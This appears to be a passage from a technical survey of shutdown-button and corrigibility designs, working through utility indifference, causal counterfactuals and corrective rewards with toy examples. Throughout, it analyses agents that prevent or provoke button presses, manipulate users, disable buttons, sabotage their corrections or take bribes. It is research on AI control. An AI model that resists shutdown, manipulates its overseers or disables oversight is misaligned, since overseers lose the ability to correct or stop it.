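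The agent doesn't destroy the button, as the designers wanted, but its actual utility is 0 every time. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, but there are no paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button and the paperclips add no utility. An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and get 9.

A longer game has a similar result. The agent has ten steps and can make one paperclip in each, but people will press the button once it has made eight. Its utility is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if the button is pressed. One commenter calculated that the agent should, with probability 5/9, make paperclips until people press the button, and otherwise shut down immediately. This is worth 50/9, or about 5.6, by the agent's own rule, but its true expected utility is only 10/9, or about 1.1. The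 agent could have had a utility of 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping, without interfering with the button or causing people to press it.

### Causal utility mixing

These games go badly because the agent has to find a probability of a press that agrees with its own choice. A simpler proposal returns to fixed weights. A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* calls it *causal utility mixing*, and has the agent maximise

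$$\lambda_N\,E[U_N \mid do(a), do(\text{no press})] + \lambda_S\,E[U_S \mid do(a), do(\text{press})].$$

The designers choose the weights $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_S$ based on how worried they are at the start that they will need to shut the agent down. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, watching the coin and building the arm both score 3.75. Connecting the button to the asteroid no longer affects the score, so the agent launches the rocket. It also still prefers machines that stop on command, with the same scores as before, 7.925 to −242.5.

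The agent will still build disobedient machines if they add more than a third as much to $U_N$ as they subtract from $U_S$. Multiplying $U_S$ by a constant has the same effect as raising its weight, so the designers must decide how a unit of one function compares with a unit of the other. A scale that suits small decisions may leave the agent too willing to sacrifice shutdown when it thinks a great deal is at stake.

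The commenter introduced the rule to deal with the virus that makes people more intelligent and rewrites their values. Intervening removes the agent's reward for preventing a press, but the agent still has a reason to release the virus, because it works sooner than careful studies. Suppose that, with no press, the studies are worth 10 and the virus 12. If the weights are 0.75 for no press and 0.25 for a press, the agent releases the virus unless $U_S$ rates it at least 6 lower than the studies. The protection therefore depends on the designers writing a good description of safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues regard as a difficult problem in its own right.

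The impossibility proof still applies to causal utility mixing. With equal weights, it ranks the four bets on the war between Northland and Southland as Thornley's neutral agent does, so it violates sane pure bets. It can also violate weak indifference. Suppose the arm lowers the value of the agent's work by 1 but makes a shutdown slightly tidier, raising its value from 0 to 0.1. The arm is then worth 9 given no press and 0.1 given a press, while watching is worth 5 given no press and 0 given a press. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to build the arm. Causal utility mixing scores the arm at 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 3.025 and watching at 3.75, so it ranks watching higher. Violating weak indifference seems right here, because the condition uses averages that the arm can distort.

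The commenter also doubts that any utility function represents the rule. An ordinary utility function assigns values to what happens, while this rule gives a quarter of its weight to a press even when no press is possible. The commenter leaves open whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep such a rule.

### Intervening in only part of the formula

It is easy to make too small a change to the 2015 design. A designer might leave the two branches of the utility function as they are and intervene only inside the correction term:

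$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})\,; a] - E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})\,; a].$$

For the coin, $f$ is now 5 − 0 = 5, whether or not the agent builds the arm. The agent still receives this correction only when the button is pressed, and the arm determines when that happens.

| Where the formula intervenes | Arm, heads | Arm, tails | Score of the arm | Score of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
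| Nowhere | 10 | 0 + 10 | **10** | 5 |
| In the correction term only | 10 | 0 + 5 | **7.5** | 5 |
| Throughout | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, the agent keeps its winnings on heads and exchanges a worthless result on tails for the average of the heads and tails results. It would give up anything less than 2.5 for this exchange. In the last row, the agent scores an act by $E[U_N \mid do(a), do(\text{no press})]$, so tails counts as 0 even if the arm would press the button.

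The halfway version stops the infinite improbability drive. If the agent buys the one-in-a-million lottery ticket and arranges a press whenever it loses, the correction on a loss is only 9.001, the true average value of working with the ticket. The plan scores about 9.002, compared with 1,009 under the 2015 correction. Ordinary work without the ticket is worth 10, so the agent doesn't buy it. The agent can still insure itself against bad luck by having its button pressed, but it can no longer plan as if the bad luck won't happen.

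If the correction also depends on how the coin landed, it is 0 on tails, so the remaining gain disappears. This correction is defined even when a press was certain, because the designers intervene on the button.

### What the agent can no longer learn from a press

An agent that cuts the button off from its causes also ignores evidence about whether the button will be pressed. In an example from a commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and every other outcome is worth 0. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. But under Taylor and Olah's rule, a press has probability 0.5 whatever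 the coin shows, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

Another commenter replied that this is what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the designers wanted the agent to ignore effects through the button. The answer was that a good agent should respond to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens. If people look alarmed, the agent should infer that its goal may be wrong and start to limit the damage.

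This second demand seems reasonable, and fixed weights can violate it badly. Suppose a project is worth 10 under $U_N$ if it continues and −20 under $U_S$ if a shutdown interrupts it, while waiting is worth 0 either way. Causal utility mixing gives the project a score of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, so the agent would begin it even if there were a 99 per cent chance that the programmers would press the button. The commenter who proposed the rule also proposed that the agent switch to $U_S$ once the press is certain, but the project would already have begun by then.

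A more general worry, from Arbital, is that such an agent may assign zero or near-zero probability to the actual world. For example, if the programmers always press the button when they see smoke, a world with smoke and an unpressed button never occurs, yet the agent may plan mainly for that world.

People could exploit an agent that values deals as if the button will stay unpressed. Suppose a stranger asks the agent for 1 now and promises 2 later if the button remains unpressed, and the agent knows that the programmers are about to press it. The agent values the deal at +1 and accepts. If the stranger instead promised 2 only if the programmers don't walk towards the button, the agent would refuse, because walking comes before the press and the intervention doesn't change its probability. Designers therefore have to choose which link between the programmers' decision and the shutdown to cut.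 *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes another way to cut such a link, and Armstrong and O'Rourke use a causal counterfactual that relies on an event outside the agent's influence.

### Armstrong's lottery

Armstrong at first thought that causal counterfactuals allowed infinite improbability drives too. His example is an agent that will receive one of two utility functions, $u$ or $v$. People will choose between them later, with equal probability if the agent does nothing, but the agent can force their choice. The agent also holds a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can use the prize to raise the chosen function to 1. Otherwise $u$ stays at 0 and $v$ at 0.5.

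If people choose $u$, its expected value is 0.1. If they choose $v$, its expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each choice has an original probability of one half, so doing nothing is worth 0.325. If the agent instead forces people to choose $u$ if and only if the ticket wins, the value of $u$ given that they choose it is 1. A correction that raises the value of $v$ to match would make this plan worth 1, while one that keeps the two choices at their original probabilities would make it worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

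Taylor objected that these corrections condition on people's choice, and that the causal version avoids the problem. The ticket example supports this. If somebody sets the choice from outside, the ticket still wins one time in ten, so $u$ is worth 0.1 and $v$ is worth 0.55 whatever the agent had arranged. The plan scores 0.325, the same as doing nothing. Armstrong replied that he had misunderstood what Taylor meant by a causal counterfactual, and removed the reference from the post.

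The post's own remedy, *stratified indifference*, is a different kind of counterfactual. It sorts the possibilities by what people would have chosen if the agent had performed a default act, written $\varnothing$, and holds the agent to that choice whatever it does instead:

$$E_s(a) = P(u\,; \varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,u}[u\,; a] + P(v\,; \varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,v}[v\,; a].$$

Here $P(u\,; \varnothing)$ is the probability that people would choose $u$ after the default act, and $E_{\varnothing,u}$ is an average over the circumstances in which they would do so.

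In the lottery, forcing the choice leaves the first average at 0.1. It lowers the second from 0.55 to 0.5, because when the ticket wins, the agent spends the prize on $u$ in cases where people would have chosen $v$. The plan scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent prefers to do nothing. If an act instead raised the value of $u$ to 1 and lowered that of $v$ to 0.5 without any sorting, while people separately became less likely to choose $u$, the score would be 0.75. Stratified indifference can therefore give a real improvement a higher score than a rearrangement that produces the same averages.

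If watching is the default in the coin example, nobody would press the button by default, so the agent judges both acts by $U_N$ and each scores 5. If work on tails were worth 1 instead of 0, watching would score 5.5 and the arm would score 5, because the arm would interrupt work that has some value.

But a shutdown button is an awkward case for this method. Taylor pointed out that people would probably have no reason to shut down an agent that did nothing. The agent would then give $U_S$ almost no weight, even while people were trying to stop it from doing something else. Taylor suggested thinking of people as patient or impatient, where only impatient people would shut down an idle agent. The agent tries to find out which kind they are, and in some cases it ignores the shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed with this description.

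Armstrong also says the agent has no particular desire to keep the mechanism by which people choose its utility function. He says it is not reflectively stable either, meaning it may want to rewrite itself to follow a different rule, though he thinks extra compensation could make it stable. But a shutdown button is meant to let people respond to what the agent actually does, and most of that purpose is lost if the agent obeys only the instructions people would have given an idle machine.

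### Is the switching problem already solved?

The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These resources describe the search for an agent that lets people switch its utility function from $U_1$ to $U_2$ by pressing a button. Workshops with mathematicians had produced no really good ideas. One clever proposal turned out to be equivalent to an agent that believes nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent has a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because if setbacks always led to a press, it would conclude that setbacks couldn't happen.

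A commenter replied that Armstrong's method, with a known adjustment to prevent the agent from managing the news, "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to make up for the longer walk. The size of the increase depends on his position and the traffic when the button is pressed.

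This answers the objection about terrifying the user. If Bob hits a traffic jam and then frightens Alice into pressing the button, he gains nothing, because his payment depends on how far he is from the bridge given the jam. In the coin example, the same adjustment gives the agent a correction of 0 on tails, and the arm scores 5. Believing that nobody can press the button is harmful when the agent reaches that belief by conditioning, because it then also concludes that nothing can happen that would lead to a press. An agent that imagines the same jam with the button unpressed doesn't draw that conclusion.

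But according to the resources, the agent should also preserve the switching code when it can edit itself, and install the same button in any robots it builds. The commenter says Bob wouldn't spend even one extra second on a route that passed close to both destinations, because the payment will cover any delay. If the payment keeps Bob's expected reward the same whatever he has done beforehand, it will also cover the consequences of leaving his radio receiver at home, so he would leave it behind if carrying it slowed him down at all. The adjustment solves the problem of who controls the button, but gives Bob no reason to make sure he can still respond to it.

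Another participant in the same discussion asked what Yudkowsky and Soares thought of a shutdown proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which also replaces conditional probabilities with *do* operations. One critic argued that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that maximise expected utility and gives weak reasons for this restriction. A defender of the restriction challenged critics to describe a very intelligent agent of another kind whose goals people could switch with a button without the same failures. Someone suggested Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences.

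## Replacing the event with one the agent cannot influence

An agent that reasons about its button by intervention can still influence whether anyone presses it. Designers can instead tie the agent's goal to a substitute event that the agent cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two ways to construct such an event and two related methods, and they test all four on a robot that hands out wristbands.

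### Riggable and unriggable events

An agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. Its *policy* is a rule that gives each act a probability after each history. Every event $X$ has an indicator $I_X$, which assigns to each complete history the probability that $X$ happened in it. This can lie between 0 and 1, because a complete history doesn't always settle whether $X$ happened. Let $I_X^\pi(h)$ be the expected value of the indicator after history $h$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The event is *unriggable* if

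$$I_X^\pi(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every history $h$ and every two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

This is a form of act-state independence for an agent that acts more than once. Pearl's condition, that an event be equally probable under two interventions, must now hold for whole policies and after every history. The agent may still learn about the event. A robot that is unsure whether someone is an adult can ask for identification, which moves the probability to 0 or 1, but the expected probability after asking equals the probability before.

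The definition also allows the agent to change what the event depends on. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) therefore distinguishes unriggable processes from *uninfluenceable* ones, which meet a stronger condition. An agent can sometimes completely invert a process that is merely unriggable. Suppose half the people at a concert are adults, half are teenagers, and the staff plan to give wristbands only to the adults. If a robot could reverse this instruction before anyone arrived, only teenagers would get wristbands, but the probability of getting one would still be one half. Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a sure loss of reward under every goal it might end up with in order to push its learning in a favourable direction.

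### The wristband robot

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot works at the entrance of a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and a person's appearance correctly shows whether they are at least 18 with probability 2/3. The robot can give a person a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID and assign the wristband correctly. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the ID and corrects any mistake. Later the same robot serves drinks at the bar.

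The robot loses 1 whenever it asks for ID and 1 whenever a human corrects its mistake. At the bar it gains 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without. In symbols,

$$R_a = -I_p - I_i, \qquad R_d = I_d\,(2I_w - 1),$$

where the indicators stand for a penalty ($p$), an ID check by the robot ($i$), a drink ($d$) and a wristband ($w$).

Each reward works well alone. With $R_a$ only, the robot sorts people by apparent age, and with $R_d$ only, it serves exactly those who have wristbands. When the designers add the two rewards together, the robot gives everyone a wristband.

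If the robot sorts people by apparent age, a human corrects a mistake with probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. Half the people end up with wristbands, and each brings in 1 at the bar, so the robot scores 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, a human removes a wrong one with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. Otherwise it sells a drink, so it scores 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The wristband event is riggable because the robot's actions change its probability, which is 1/2 if the robot sorts people, 199/200 if it gives everyone a wristband and 1/200 if it refuses everyone. The reward for drinks has the form $I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$, which equals $R_1$ if the event happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a *compound reward* and define it only for unriggable events, because a riggable event gives the agent a reason to change the event's probability.

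All four of their remedies make the robot sort people by apparent age again. The table shows what each remedy requires and how it scores the two policies.

| Reward | Unriggable event required | Sort by apparent age | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 149/300 | **99/100** |
| Policy counterfactual | the method builds one | **50/300** | 49/300 |
| Causal counterfactual | designers must find two | **1/600** | 0 |
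| Effective disbelief | designers must find one | **1/600** | 0 |
| Corrective reward | none | **−1/300** | −1/200 |

### Asking what would have happened

The *policy counterfactual* replaces $X$ with the event $Y$ that $X$ would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible starting state $s$, the designers work out how likely $X$ would be under the default. They then average over the starting states, using the agent's current probabilities for them:

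$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(X \mid s, \pi_0), \qquad R(Y) = I_Y R_1 + (1 - I_Y) R_0.$$

This event is always unriggable, even if $X$ is not. The agent can learn more about how things stood at the start, but it can't change them.

If the default is to check everybody's ID, a person would have a wristband under it exactly if they were an adult, so $I_Y$ is the probability that the person is an adult. The robot gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a teenager, whether or not they have a wristband. Giving wristbands to people who look young adds penalties but no sales, so sorting is better by 1/300. The default need not be a good policy. Always choosing "check ID" scores −1 under the original reward, because every check reduces the reward and that choice makes the robot serve drinks at random at the bar.

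The method removes people's influence over the event as well as the agent's, so the wristband no longer controls what the robot does. If the staff decided to give wristbands to some 17-year-olds for an alcohol-free event at the bar, the robot would refuse to serve them. With a shutdown button, the agent would respond to whether people would have pressed it under the default policy, as in stratified indifference, and a real press would matter only as evidence about that. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the method isn't useful when people need actual control.

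### Counting only the cases outside the agent's control

The *causal counterfactual* is meant to leave the real event in charge. The designers look for two unriggable events, $Y_1$ to stand in for $X$ and $Y_0$ to stand in for its absence, and use the reward

$$R(Y_0, Y_1) = I_{Y_1} R_1 + I_{Y_0} R_0.$$

The events must satisfy three further conditions:

- After any history, $Y_1$ is no more probable than the lowest probability to which the agent could reduce $X$, and $Y_0$ is no more probable than the lowest to which it could reduce the absence of $X$.
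- Each stand-in is independent of the reward attached to it.
- After every history, at least one of them is still possible.

Once $X$ is certain not to happen, the first condition makes the probability of $Y_1$ zero, so only $R_0$ matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then follows a policy that maximises $R_0$, and that it follows one that maximises $R_1$ once $X$ is certain to happen.

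For the robot, $Y_1$ is the event that the person is an adult and a human checks their ID, and $Y_0$ is the event that the person is a teenager and a human checks. Each has probability 1/200, which is also the lowest the robot could make the probability that the person has a wristband, or the probability that they don't. Whenever a human checks, the person's age alone determines whether they have a wristband. So if the robot serves only people with wristbands, the drinks are worth 1/200 to it whatever it does at the door. Only the expected penalty depends on what it does there, and this is 1/300 for sorting and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband.

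The causal counterfactual removes the agent's reward for using its influence, but it assumes that some cases are outside that influence. An agent that could make a press either certain or impossible could reduce the probability of either result to zero. Both stand-ins would then need to have probability zero, which the third condition rules out. The agent that can lower the probability of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9 leaves room for two stand-ins with a probability of at most 0.1 each. If it later gained complete control of the button, no suitable stand-ins would be left.

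*Effective disbelief* makes the robot act as if a human checked every ID. Let $Z$ be the event that no human checks. The robot receives its original reward if a human checks and a constant $c$ if not. After history $h$, a policy $\pi$ is then worth

$$c\,I_Z(h) + I_{\text{not-}Z}(h)\,V_{\text{not-}Z}(R, \pi, h),$$

where the last factor is the value the policy would have if $Z$ were impossible. Since $Z$ is unriggable, the policy affects only that factor, so the robot ranks policies by it. With $c = 0$, sorting is worth 1/100 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/600. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, a human who checks finds a mistake half the time, so the penalties cancel the sales.

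This would no longer work if the robot could affect how often humans check. With $c = 0$, attracting enough attention to double the number of checks would double the score for sorting to 1/300. A suitable $c$ might remove this incentive, but the designers would have to know the value of the robot's work in advance, as they did with a fixed shutdown payoff. Effective disbelief therefore assumes that the agent cannot influence the event. Even when this is true, the agent will bet at any odds that a human will check.

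### Compensating at the moment of change

Corrective rewards don't need an unriggable event. The robot works for $R_a$ at the door and for $R_d$ at the bar, and between the two it receives

$$C(h) = V^*(R_a, h) - V(R_d, \pi, h),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best available policy. The second term deducts the profit from extra wristbands before the robot can make it. While it is still at the door, the robot therefore compares only the expected penalties, −1/300 and −1/200. The correction leaves the robot's influence over wristbands intact and makes it unprofitable. If mistakes carried no penalty, the robot would have no preference about whom to give wristbands to.

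Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction isn't stable, because an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward. They suggest deducting only $1 - \varepsilon$ times the value of the new reward, for some small $\varepsilon$. But the robot then keeps a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its reward for sales. Giving everyone a wristband increases expected sales by 199/200 − 1/2 = 99/200 and expected penalties by 1/600, so the robot goes back to doing this once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/297, or about 0.3 per cent. The safe range for $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the penalties, which the designers would have to know in advance.

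Corrective rewards are also useful in training, when humans sometimes override what an agent would have done. Sarsa, a common learning method, estimates the value of an act partly from the next act the agent takes. If humans often interrupt the agent, it would therefore learn to put a lower value on whatever it does just before an interruption. The correction adds back the difference between the value of the act the agent would have taken and the value of the one that replaced it. Q-learning needs no correction because it uses the best available next act, whether or not the agent takes it.

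A shutdown button is harder to handle than a change at a fixed time because people need to be able to press it in response to what the agent does. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make a process that can't be rigged, designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If the agent is to learn its goal by asking a parent, for example, they have to define "asking" and "parent". Most later designs therefore let the agent influence the button but are meant to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so.

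### Incentives that survive in Holtman's factory

In Holtman's simulated car factory, people can press a button to stop petrol-car production. A correction of the same form takes effect whenever they press it, and the agent calculates the correction from the moment of the press. With this correction, the agent no longer lobbies for an earlier or later press, even when one lobbying action could shift the press by five steps.

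The step at which the calculation starts affects the agent's incentive to lobby. Holtman also tried a version that averaged over both possible button states, to avoid dividing by zero, but started the calculation one step before the press. This effectively counts the last action before the press twice. If the agent was lobbying during that step, it also built nine petrol cars, worth 2 each under the normal reward and −2 each under the new one, so the correction includes a bonus of 9 × 4 = 36. The agent values early rewards more than late ones, so when its lobbying was powerful enough, it lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner.

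Even with the right starting point, the agent may have other reasons to touch the button. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button, and varied how many cars it built in the step when it interfered. The agent left the button alone when interfering reduced production by 1 or 2 per cent, was indifferent when production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button when interfering raised production by even 1 per cent. The correction had removed every advantage that came from the change of reward, but the agent still had an incentive to build extra cars.

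Holtman's solution is to make interference difficult or penalise it. In one design, people in a remote control centre keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and "press the button" by stopping. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Designers could also penalise the agent when any object enters a safety zone around its hardware, though the agent might find gaps in the definition. The agent can still influence the event, so these measures work only while the difficulty or penalty outweighs anything it could gain.

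The same is true of the arm that presses the button after a lost bet. Holtman let the agent build the arm without using any resources. Instead of producing the usual 10 cars, the agent could then gamble, producing 20 if it won and none if it lost. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. With Holtman's correction, it was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled at 0.6 and above, as expected from the odds alone. But the agent could gamble only by building the arm, so it still caused presses. Holtman argues that it would not build the arm if it could gamble without one and if the arm used up resources.

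An agent can also influence the correction instead of the button. The correction subtracts what an agent with only the new reward function would earn after the press. Holtman's agent found that it could build a device that reads its reward function and slows electric-car production if it finds only the new function. The real agent keeps its combined function after the press, so the device would go off only in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate the correction. This lowers the amount subtracted and so raises the compensation. The agent gave up production to build the device, and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*. The improved correction keeps the combined function in place even in the imagined futures, so the device has nothing to detect.

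Holtman's agent protects its reward function, but a large enough bribe can persuade it to allow a change. In one simulation, a visitor offers it free petrol cars to delete the correction. It turns down four cars and accepts six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty would devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, and would give in to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its function.

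Like the 2015 correction, Holtman's leaves the agent unwilling to sacrifice anything for what it will need only after a press. In another simulation, the agent could give up one car at the third step to prevent a breakdown that would end electric-car production at the tenth. It didn't, so after the press it built electric cars until the breakdown and nothing afterward. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent pursuing the new reward from that point would score less than 5. With this penalty, the agent prevented the breakdown. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

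### The person who decides whether to press

Holtman treats the people who press the button as part of the physical world, but a press is useful only if they press at the right time. Carey and Everitt make this an explicit requirement. They call a human *vigilant* if

$$E[U \mid \text{what the human knows}] < E[U_{\text{shutdown}} \mid \text{what the human knows}]$$

always leads to a shutdown request, where $U$ is the human's own utility. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent does no net harm if it always obeys, ensures that the human is vigilant, and can be shut down without harm on average.

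The guarantee for utility indifference, Proposition 16, covers only the requests that an agent actually receives. One of its four conditions is that every first act the agent considers best leaves the human vigilant. This condition rules out by assumption the most troubling kind of influence, since much of the purpose of a safe design is to keep people able to judge when to press the button.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which this assumption is false. A user is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. A manipulated user sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they would want. The agent's normal reward is slightly higher if it manipulates the user, so an agent with utility indifference does so and then follows whatever instruction it receives. The user's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than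 if the agent had shut down.

Replacing the condition on the request with an intervention doesn't change the result. Proposition 17 gives weaker requirements for this version. The agent needs some obedient policy, but it need not be able to obey after every first act it might consider, and the request may be certain or impossible. But the proposition still assumes that the agent's best policies keep the human vigilant, and in the example the agent manipulates the user just as before. As with Holtman's extra cars, the incentive comes from the normal reward and doesn't pass through the button.

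Carey and Everitt propose imposing the requirements directly, by having the agent maximise its reward only over policies that guarantee obedience, vigilance and harmless shutdown. This is certain to work if such a policy exists, but checking for vigilance and harm requires the human's utility function. Designers who had that function could give it to the agent instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. It isn't clear how close these would come to a requirement that the human be vigilant with probability 1.

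### Giving the agent the power to refuse

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* lets the agent refuse shutdown requests and other changes to its goal without penalty. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to avoid them in some other way. Hudson then gives the agent a new goal, under which refusing is no longer worthwhile.

Each action now consists of a basic act $a$ and a setting, which is either "accept" or "refuse". The new reward is

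$$R_C = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \;\;\text{if the agent accepts,}$$

and the same without the bonus $\delta$ if it refuses. Here $Q_G$ is the total future value the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if it performed $a$ in state $s$ and refused any change. The agent receives this prediction as its reward immediately and cares about nothing later. It therefore loses nothing if people then shut it down.

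The table applies this to the agent that could leave its button alone, prevent a press or cause one. Shutdown is worth 0 under the original goal, and the bonus is 1.

| First act | Original goal, accepts | Original goal, refuses | New goal, refuses | New goal, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | **10** | 10 | **11** |
| Prevent the press | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

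If the agent had to accept shutdown under its original goal, it would prevent the press, because doing so scores 8.1 and leaving the button alone scores 5. Once it can refuse, it leaves the button alone, and the new goal preserves this choice while changing the setting to "accept". The agent receives the bonus for this setting whether or not a request arrives, so it doesn't gain by provoking one. An arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails doesn't raise the score either, because the prediction assumes that the agent would refuse and carry on working, and so still includes the cases where the coin lands tails.

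Hudson proves that this goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes, and that until the first request the agent performs as well, measured by the original goal, as one that had kept that goal. The proof assumes that the original goal attaches no value to which goal the agent has. The performance result also assumes that an act has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. People may well treat an agent differently if they know it will accept correction, though Hudson expects this to benefit the agent.

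Hudson's extension covers secondary agents, which the first agent builds or puts in its place. It lets an agent refuse changes to all its descendants as well, and penalises every act that creates a descendant without the same kind of goal. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain from such an act. Designers must know which acts to penalise, and a large penalty also gives the agent a strong reason to look for an act that the definition doesn't cover.

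Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a grid. The agent had to cross a tile that requested shutdown 90 per cent of the time, but it could disable the tile by pressing a button elsewhere. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of final tests, or nearly every time they received a request. None of the four alternatives exceeded 10 per cent in that setting, although two of them gave the agent extra reward for accepting. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile in 62.5 per cent of runs, which is consistent with the first column of the table.

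In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could lead to a request to change their goal. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid those fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting changes worked about as well as the transformation. But agents with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a request. A 2026 revision adds a test in which prompt instructions made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. This is encouraging, but a test that prompts a model to follow a goal is much weaker evidence than one that trains it to have the goal.

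Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the transformed agent from preventing a change when doing so loses it no utility, so designers must ensure that disrupting the channel for requests loses the agent at least a little utility. The agent also performs whichever basic act its original goal would favour if it could refuse requests. If disabling the button raised production by 1 per cent, as in Holtman's factory, the agent would set itself to accept every request and disable the button anyway.

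## Theorems with one probability function over acts and states

The designs for shutdown buttons all start from the agent's utilities and its probabilities for a press, whereas a *representation theorem* starts from the agent's preferences. It shows that if those preferences obey certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Designers can learn from such a theorem which preferences they can describe with probabilities and utilities, and how far the preferences determine those numbers.

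The theorem doesn't prove that the probabilities match the agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is confused about bets and chooses among them as if a coin had a 60 per cent chance of heads, although past tosses have led the person to believe the chance is 40 per cent.

### What Savage's theorem can measure

Savage derived probabilities from preferences between bets. Suppose an agent would rather win a prize if $E$ happens than win it if $F$ happens. Savage takes this to mean that the agent considers $E$ more probable. His axiom P4 requires the agent to prefer the same bet whatever the size of the prize. If the agent's preferences satisfy P4 and Savage's other axioms, exactly one probability function fits those preferences.

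The test fails if the agent can influence the event. Suppose the probability that someone presses a button is 0.5, and the agent can lower this to 0.1 at a cost of 1 but can't raise it. Apart from the bet, the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button.

| Prize | Value of a bet on a press | Value of a bet on no press |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | **8** |

With a prize of 2, interfering isn't worthwhile, so the two bets are equally good. With a prize of 10, an agent that has bet on no press will interfere, and the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. By Savage's test, the agent considers the two events equally probable when the prize is 2 and "no press" more probable when it is 10. These preferences are sensible, but they violate P4.

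The remedy is again to redescribe the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Length of life would be a natural choice of states, but smoking affects it, so Savage's theory needs states that specify how the smoker's body would respond to smoking. The encyclopedia describes this requirement as a serious problem for the theorem. Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but his sure-thing principle P2 is plausible only if the agent considers the states independent of its acts. An analyst therefore has to know some of the agent's beliefs before measuring them.

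Savage's axioms require that an outcome be equally desirable in every state. If lemonade is better on a hot day, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the axioms also require the agent to rank all functions from states to outcomes, including one that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a cold day. That act is impossible, and describing outcomes in more detail adds more impossible acts for the agent to rank.

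### Preferences over propositions

Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems by having the agent rank propositions. "The coin lands heads", "somebody presses the button" and "I build the arm" are all in one ranking and have probabilities. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, contrasts Bolker-Jeffrey theory with theories based on gambles. A gamble might assign fine weather to heads and rain to tails, although no coin can control the weather, so people have to imagine a world with different causal laws to rank it. Jeffrey instead combines propositions with "or". "Fine weather or rain" describes no new mechanism, and each possibility keeps the probability it already had. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

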